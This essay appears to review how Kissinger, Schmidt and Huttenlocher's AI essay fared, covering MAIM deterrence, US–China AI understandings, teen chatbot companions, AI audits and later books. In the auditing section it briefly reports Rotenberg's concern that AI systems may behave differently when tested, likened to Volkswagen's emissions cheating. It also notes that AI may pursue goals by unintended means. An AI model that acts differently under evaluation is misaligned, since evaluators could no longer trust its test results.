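If every government expects this response, none will try to seize a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they believe it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend clarifying the escalation ladder, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. The last idea is copied from the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers would stay vulnerable.

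In 2019 Schmidt and his co-authors worried that fear might lead states to strike first. Six years later, he was relying on the threat of early sabotage to keep the peace. The newer scheme also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage would usually reveal which, and that the threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections.

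Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do the inspecting, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". It would examine code on site and report only whether the project complied. This would address the essay's problem that a negotiator who discloses an advantage loses it. But both governments would have to trust the inspecting software, which is no easier to check than the software it inspects.

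*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM, deterrence through the threat of sabotage, as promising but seriously limited. Sabotage could escalate into war, and it would probably slow AI down rather than halt it. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better computer security, though desirable for almost every other reason, would therefore make this form of deterrence less stable. MAIM also does nothing about the drones and cyber tools that states already have.

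### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have made more progress on human control than on counting or inspection. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was close to the rule Schmidt had wanted in 2021, but it was a political statement with no means of verification.

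Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 led to further agreements. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes a regular AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that both governments had issued statements about the incident channel, but that the summit brought no major breakthrough. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

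Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. His wording leaves the scope unclear, because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first phrase would cover a drone firing at a single truck, but the second probably would not.

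That month, Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

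The Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. So the Strategist's dilemma did not prevent a modest understanding, though it may still prevent a treaty with inspections.

The essay has been right so far that AI would be hard to bring under traditional arms control. None of these US–China agreements limits a military AI capability or lets one side inspect the other's. But Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher overlooked the kind of agreement that governments found easiest. Governments have promised to keep people in charge and to call each other when something goes wrong, and neither promise requires a state to reveal its best weapons.

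### Companions for the young

"The Metamorphosis" predicts that devices such as Google Home and Alexa will learn their owners' preferences as they collect more data, and become more intimate companions. People may then feel towards AI "emotions it is incapable of reciprocating". The essay's boldest claim about private life, qualified with "it is possible", is that in many parts of the world digital companions, rather than parents, friends or teachers, may become the primary source of company and knowledge from early childhood onward.

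Schmidt gave a more vivid version in 2021, in which a parent buys a child an AI toy bear that becomes the child's best friend. He asked what would happen when the bear learned things that were wrong or that the parents didn't allow, and said no one knew how to solve the problem.

Teenagers did take up digital companions, though mostly as chatbots on phones and computers rather than as home speakers. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social purposes, such as friendship, emotional support or practising conversation.

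The same survey counts against the stronger claim that AI companions are displacing people. Of the teenagers who used them, 80% spent more time with real friends than with the AI, and only 6% spent more time with the AI. Still, almost a third found conversations with the AI at least as satisfying as those with friends.

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) suggests that the prediction about knowledge is closer to coming true than the one about companionship. More than half of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information or get help with schoolwork. Only 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. But a chatbot that helps with schoolwork doesn't replace the teacher who assigned it. Both surveys also leave out young children, while the essay's prediction covered childhood from its beginning. To test it properly, researchers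 would need to follow children for years and record whom they talk to and whom they believe.

The emotional prediction has better support. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, neutral voice or engaging voice. The voice versions seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the benefit faded with heavy use. People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialized less with other people.

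Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The experiment can't settle which, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but let participants choose how long to spend on it beyond a daily minimum. It also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it is little guide to the effects on teenagers. It does show that people can become dependent on a machine within a month. The essay also takes a position on whether the machine feels anything in return, but gives no argument for it.

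Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, became the best-known example of such attachment among the young. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Other families filed similar lawsuits. The company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and agreed to settle with several families in January 2026. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The cases are evidence that attachment can be intense and may be dangerous for some children, but they can't show how common this is.

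The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, Futurism reported that month. A business can have devoted users and still run out of money, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that people had tired of companions. But it turned the "privacy challenge" that the essay had mentioned in passing into a practical dispute. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general were trying to block the sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in its announcement that user data would be transferred with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

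## How did the essay become The Age of AI, and what changed on the way?

The essay and the book grew out of the same conversations. Huttenlocher met Schmidt when Cornell Tech was renting space in a Google building while it waited for its New York campus. The two discussed and sometimes argued about AI, and Schmidt was having similar talks with Kissinger. Conversations among all three led to "an article in The Atlantic and, eventually, the book", as Zewe (2022) wrote for MIT News in *Dan Huttenlocher ponders our human future in an age of artificial intelligence*.

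Huttenlocher told Newsweek that the three men met every Sunday during the pandemic, for two to four hours. The College of the Holy Cross library lists the book as their work "with Schuyler Schouten", who is not named on the essay. Little, Brown published *The Age of AI* on November 2, 2021, at 272 pages. It had first listed the book for September 14, at 368 pages.

Principus' notes on the book, *The Age if AI*, go through its seven chapters. All but one expand a part of the essay.

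| Chapter | What the essay had | What the book added |
|---|---|---|
| Where We Are | AlphaZero | The antibiotic halicin and the language model GPT-3 |
| How We Got Here | A paragraph on the passage from the Middle Ages to the Enlightenment | Greece and Rome, more on Kant, quantum physics |
| From Turing to Today — and Beyond | A short account of how AI differs from older software | The field's history, kinds of machine learning, typical errors, testing |
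| Global Network Platforms | One question, about whether there will be many internets or one | Search engines and social networks as forces in world politics |
| Security and World Order | Deterrence, secrecy and arms control | More on cyber weapons, and six tasks for leaders |
| AI and Human Identity | Digital companions | Work, automated decisions, people who reject AI |
| AI and the Future | Five tentative remedies | An "AI ethic" and a national commission |

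The new chapter is about services such as Google, Facebook and WeChat, which become more useful as more people join and so attract still more users. As a result, a few companies come to dominate across borders. A country that relies on a foreign platform gives the platform's home government some leverage. The chapter also returns to the essay's question about many internets and suggests that blocs of users may end up in separate realities shaped by different AI systems.

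Halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with AI and announced in early 2020, does more to strengthen the original argument. The essay had predicted discoveries like AlphaZero's in other fields, but its only example was a driverless car. The MIT researchers trained a neural network to connect the structure of molecules with their effect on bacteria. Then they had it search a library for molecules that were probably effective, probably not toxic, and unlike existing antibiotics. In the book's account, one molecule out of 61,000 qualified, but Schmidt said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the search covered 100 million compounds. The researchers could test halicin on real bacteria, and "The Metamorphosis" had ignored the need for such a test when it generalised from chess.

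Kissinger told the same audience that the researchers knew the drug worked but not why. This confuses how halicin kills bacteria with how the network found it. Biologists can study how halicin works as they would any other drug, and the MIT team had early evidence that it disrupts the electrochemical gradient across a bacterium's membrane. It was much harder to say which features of the molecule led the network to pick it out.

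GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did not fit the essay's statement that AI performs "well-specified tasks". It had learned to predict the next words of a text, but people could ask it for almost anything. In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher accordingly expect people to give AI increasingly ambiguous goals. They still deny that AI has intentions or emotions, but they add that it is likely to find "different and unintended means" of reaching the goals people set. This improves on Kissinger's 2018 essay, which described AI as choosing its own objectives, and on "The Metamorphosis", which hardly considered that a machine might pursue a human goal in a harmful way.

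### The car at the red light

"The Metamorphosis" said that some driverless cars occasionally inched forward at traffic lights for no known reason. The publisher's early description of *The Age of A.I.* dropped the qualifiers, saying that driverless cars edge forward at red lights "just like impatient humans" and that nobody could explain it. The description of the November edition leaves out the cars and mentions the antibiotic and AI-powered jets that beat human pilots in simulated dogfights. A later description opens with generative AI filling the internet with false information and warns that "we don't know how to control" AI systems, although the book itself says that "humans still control" the future.

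The book also uses the example of a self-driving car at a red light, but to reassure the reader. A network stops learning once engineers finish training it and fix its numbers, so a car trained to stop at red lights "cannot suddenly 'decide' to start running them". A fixed network won't pick up new habits, but it may still fail in conditions that nobody tested, such as low sun behind the light.

### Is the revolution unstoppable?

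In 2019, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher warned that anyone who wanted to halt AI would cede the future to people "more courageous in facing" the implications of their inventiveness. The warning is almost unchanged in the 2021 book, which describes those people as "courageous enough to face" the implications. The privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg quoted the book's version in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) and wrote, "Given the choice, most readers will opt for Team Courage." He accused the three of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adjust.

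Rotenberg also cited the book's claim that where AI outperforms people at a task, failing to use it may come to seem "perverse or even negligent". The book compares people who reject AI to the Amish and the Mennonites, and says that even they probably could not escape it. Rotenberg thought that Kissinger's scepticism of 2018 had disappeared, including his warning that AI would make bigger mistakes than people do, and make them faster.

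Rotenberg was right about the tone of these passages but careless with the rest of the book. When he quoted the line about negligence, he cut the words "at least as an adjunct to human efforts", which allow for people and AI working together. He quoted the remark that bias "besets all aspects of society" as if it were an excuse, although Kissinger and colleagues add in the same sentence that bias "merits a serious response". They also keep the 2018 warning about mistakes, writing that stock-trading algorithms occasionally miscalculate, "potentially far beyond the worst human error".

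The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* also thought Rotenberg had exaggerated, because the book has moments of "Kissingerian gloom", but found him mostly right. Schmidt had predicted that computers would increasingly go beyond what their programmers intended or understood, and the magazine suggested, "Well, maybe don't let them go there?" Its doubts about the technology have held up less well. It complained that AI's great benefit "never quite arrives", and described a Tesla's near-misses in Brooklyn. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

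The best defence of the book is a distinction that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher drew when it came out. In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, published in The Wall Street Journal, they wrote that "the advancement of AI is inevitable, but its ultimate destination is not." They wanted a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it. So they did think people could decide what AI would be used for.

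The book also has a better argument for inevitability than the appeal to courage. No company would willingly give up a tool its rivals were using, so limits on AI would have to cover a whole society or several countries at once. Yet the last of the book's six tasks for leaders is for the major powers to consider a campaign against the spread of military AI, backed by diplomacy and "the threat of force". Such a campaign would make little sense if nobody could stop the technology.

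The distinction between advance and destination leaves out speed, which people in the industry were arguing about in 2026. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). Smaller-scale research would continue.

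In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that a leading company's six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is about right, it supports the modest form of the essay's claim, that one developer can't do much by stopping alone.

It shows little about what governments could do together, because they have not tried. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants legislation that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The essay's remark about courage seems out of place here, because many of the people now asking for a slower pace build AI for a living and can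 hardly be accused of refusing to face its implications.

### What became of the five remedies

"The Metamorphosis" mentioned five possible remedies. Developers could program digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, or build simulations in which AI practised defining words such as "ethical". Societies could require human involvement in high-stakes tasks such as reading X-rays, audit and correct AI systems, and establish a field of AI ethics.

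Auditing grew more than any other theme between the essay and the book. Kissinger and colleagues suggest in the book that societies could permit an AI system only after its creators had shown through testing that it was reliable. They also want professional certification, monitoring and trained auditors. They are surprisingly relaxed about opacity, which had troubled Kissinger so much in 2018. They reason that people also learn things they cannot explain, and that societies cope with this through examinations and laws. Schmidt liked to compare AI to a teenager who can't say why he did something.

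Examiners can learn less from testing a neural network than from testing a surgeon. A surgeon shares much of their common sense, so they can infer a great deal that they did not test. A network with the same marks may still make a mistake that no surgeon would. Rotenberg raised another problem, that software can behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits in testing mode but exceeded them on the road, and he expected a sophisticated AI system to be better at changing its behavior in this way.

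By late 2026, outside auditors were working inside leading AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies decide whom to admit. The European Union has gone further, and since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. These measures still fall short of requiring every developer to prove that a system is reliable before anyone may use it.

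The call for a field of AI ethics was the least original of the five ideas. Franke objected in 2019 that much of the work the essay called for already existed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had adopted its principles on AI that May, before "The Metamorphosis" appeared. The book calls instead for an "AI ethic", a set of principles to help societies decide when to confine AI, work with it or defer to it.

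The emphasis changed in how the book treats human involvement. The essay had considered requiring a person to work alongside the AI, while the book's line about negligence suggests that people should have AI to help them. For reading an X-ray, the two may have the same result unless the doctor and the software disagree. The book gives no rule for such cases and asks whether an AI copilot should defer to a human in an emergency "or the other way around".

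Developers now train language models on invented dilemmas and grade the answers, which is something like the simulations in the essay. They did not adopt the essay's proposal that assistants refuse philosophical questions, and today's chatbots will discuss the nature of reality.

The book also revived Kissinger's 2018 proposal for a national commission, which "The Metamorphosis" had dropped. The commission's first job would be to keep the country "intellectually and strategically competitive in AI", and its second would be to study AI's cultural implications. This reversed Kissinger's 2018 priorities. Schmidt's commission on national security had just finished studying competitiveness.

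### What reviewers made of the book

The book did well with readers from outside AI. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist, called it "fascinating" in Project Syndicate. Kumar, a psychologist who had bought his copy at half price, thought it was worth the full price. Glenn (2023), in a *Book Review* for the US Army War College, found it an effective primer and thought its points about national security deserved attention, but warned that readers who knew AI well would learn little.

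Kirkus Reviews (2021) also recommended the book, though it considered the discussion of Kant padding. Publishers Weekly (2021) called the book "stolid and unimaginative" and complained that AlphaZero and halicin came up "time and time again". The complaint was fair, since these two, along with GPT-3, were also the main examples in the Wall Street Journal essay that accompanied the book's release.

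Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, both critics of the technology industry, were harsher in The American Prospect, where they argued that the book served a political and corporate agenda. Schmidt's ties to Google give the charge some weight, since he had run the company for a decade and, according to The Nation, still owned about 1% of its stock. Rotenberg's review noted that the book presents internet search as designed for the user's benefit, although search companies also want to sell advertising and keep people on their sites. But the chapter on platforms does little to promote them, since it describes services so powerful that foreign governments may have good reason to limit their use.

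### ChatGPT and *Genesis*

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote together again, publishing *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal. They argued that highly complex AI adds to human knowledge but not to human understanding. They contrasted Enlightenment science, which had advanced by steps that people could test and teach, with ChatGPT, which gave answers without showing where they came from. They had made the same argument about AlphaZero in *The Metamorphosis*, but now applied it to a machine that millions of people could use.

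They also asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, and it produced a plausible list. One title was real but had the wrong date, and ChatGPT had invented the rest. They concluded that it needed to "know and convey what it doesn't know". Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In an autumn 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%.

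The article is gloomier than the book. "The Metamorphosis" had described AI as "neither malicious nor kind", but in the article Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked what would happen if "an element of malice" emerged. They worried that people might obey machines they did not understand, and that it might be impossible to control the technology completely. Yet they wanted to limit society's reliance on AI through cultural norms "rather than legal enforcement", which is odd because their book had called for certification and compliance monitoring.

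The weakest passage borrows from quantum physics. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher suggested that if observation creates reality, AI's very fast observations might change "the fabric of reality itself". But in physics, any suitable interaction with a measuring instrument can be an observation. Such instruments worked for decades without AI, and using AI to read the results gives them no new power over the world.

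Kissinger and Schmidt wrote the next book, *Genesis*, with Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former chief research and strategy officer, and without Huttenlocher. It appeared in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. The title page adds "with Eleanor Runde", whom Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had thanked for her research on their ChatGPT article. The eight chapters include ones on politics, security, prosperity and science, but no chapter title refers to companions or childhood.

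The publisher says *Genesis* charts a course between "blind faith and unjustified fear", much like the middle way *The Age of AI* took in 2021. The publisher also writes of AI that "gains agency" and may usurp people's power of independent judgment. Five years earlier, Kissinger and Schmidt had called it "out of order" to ascribe human qualities to AI.
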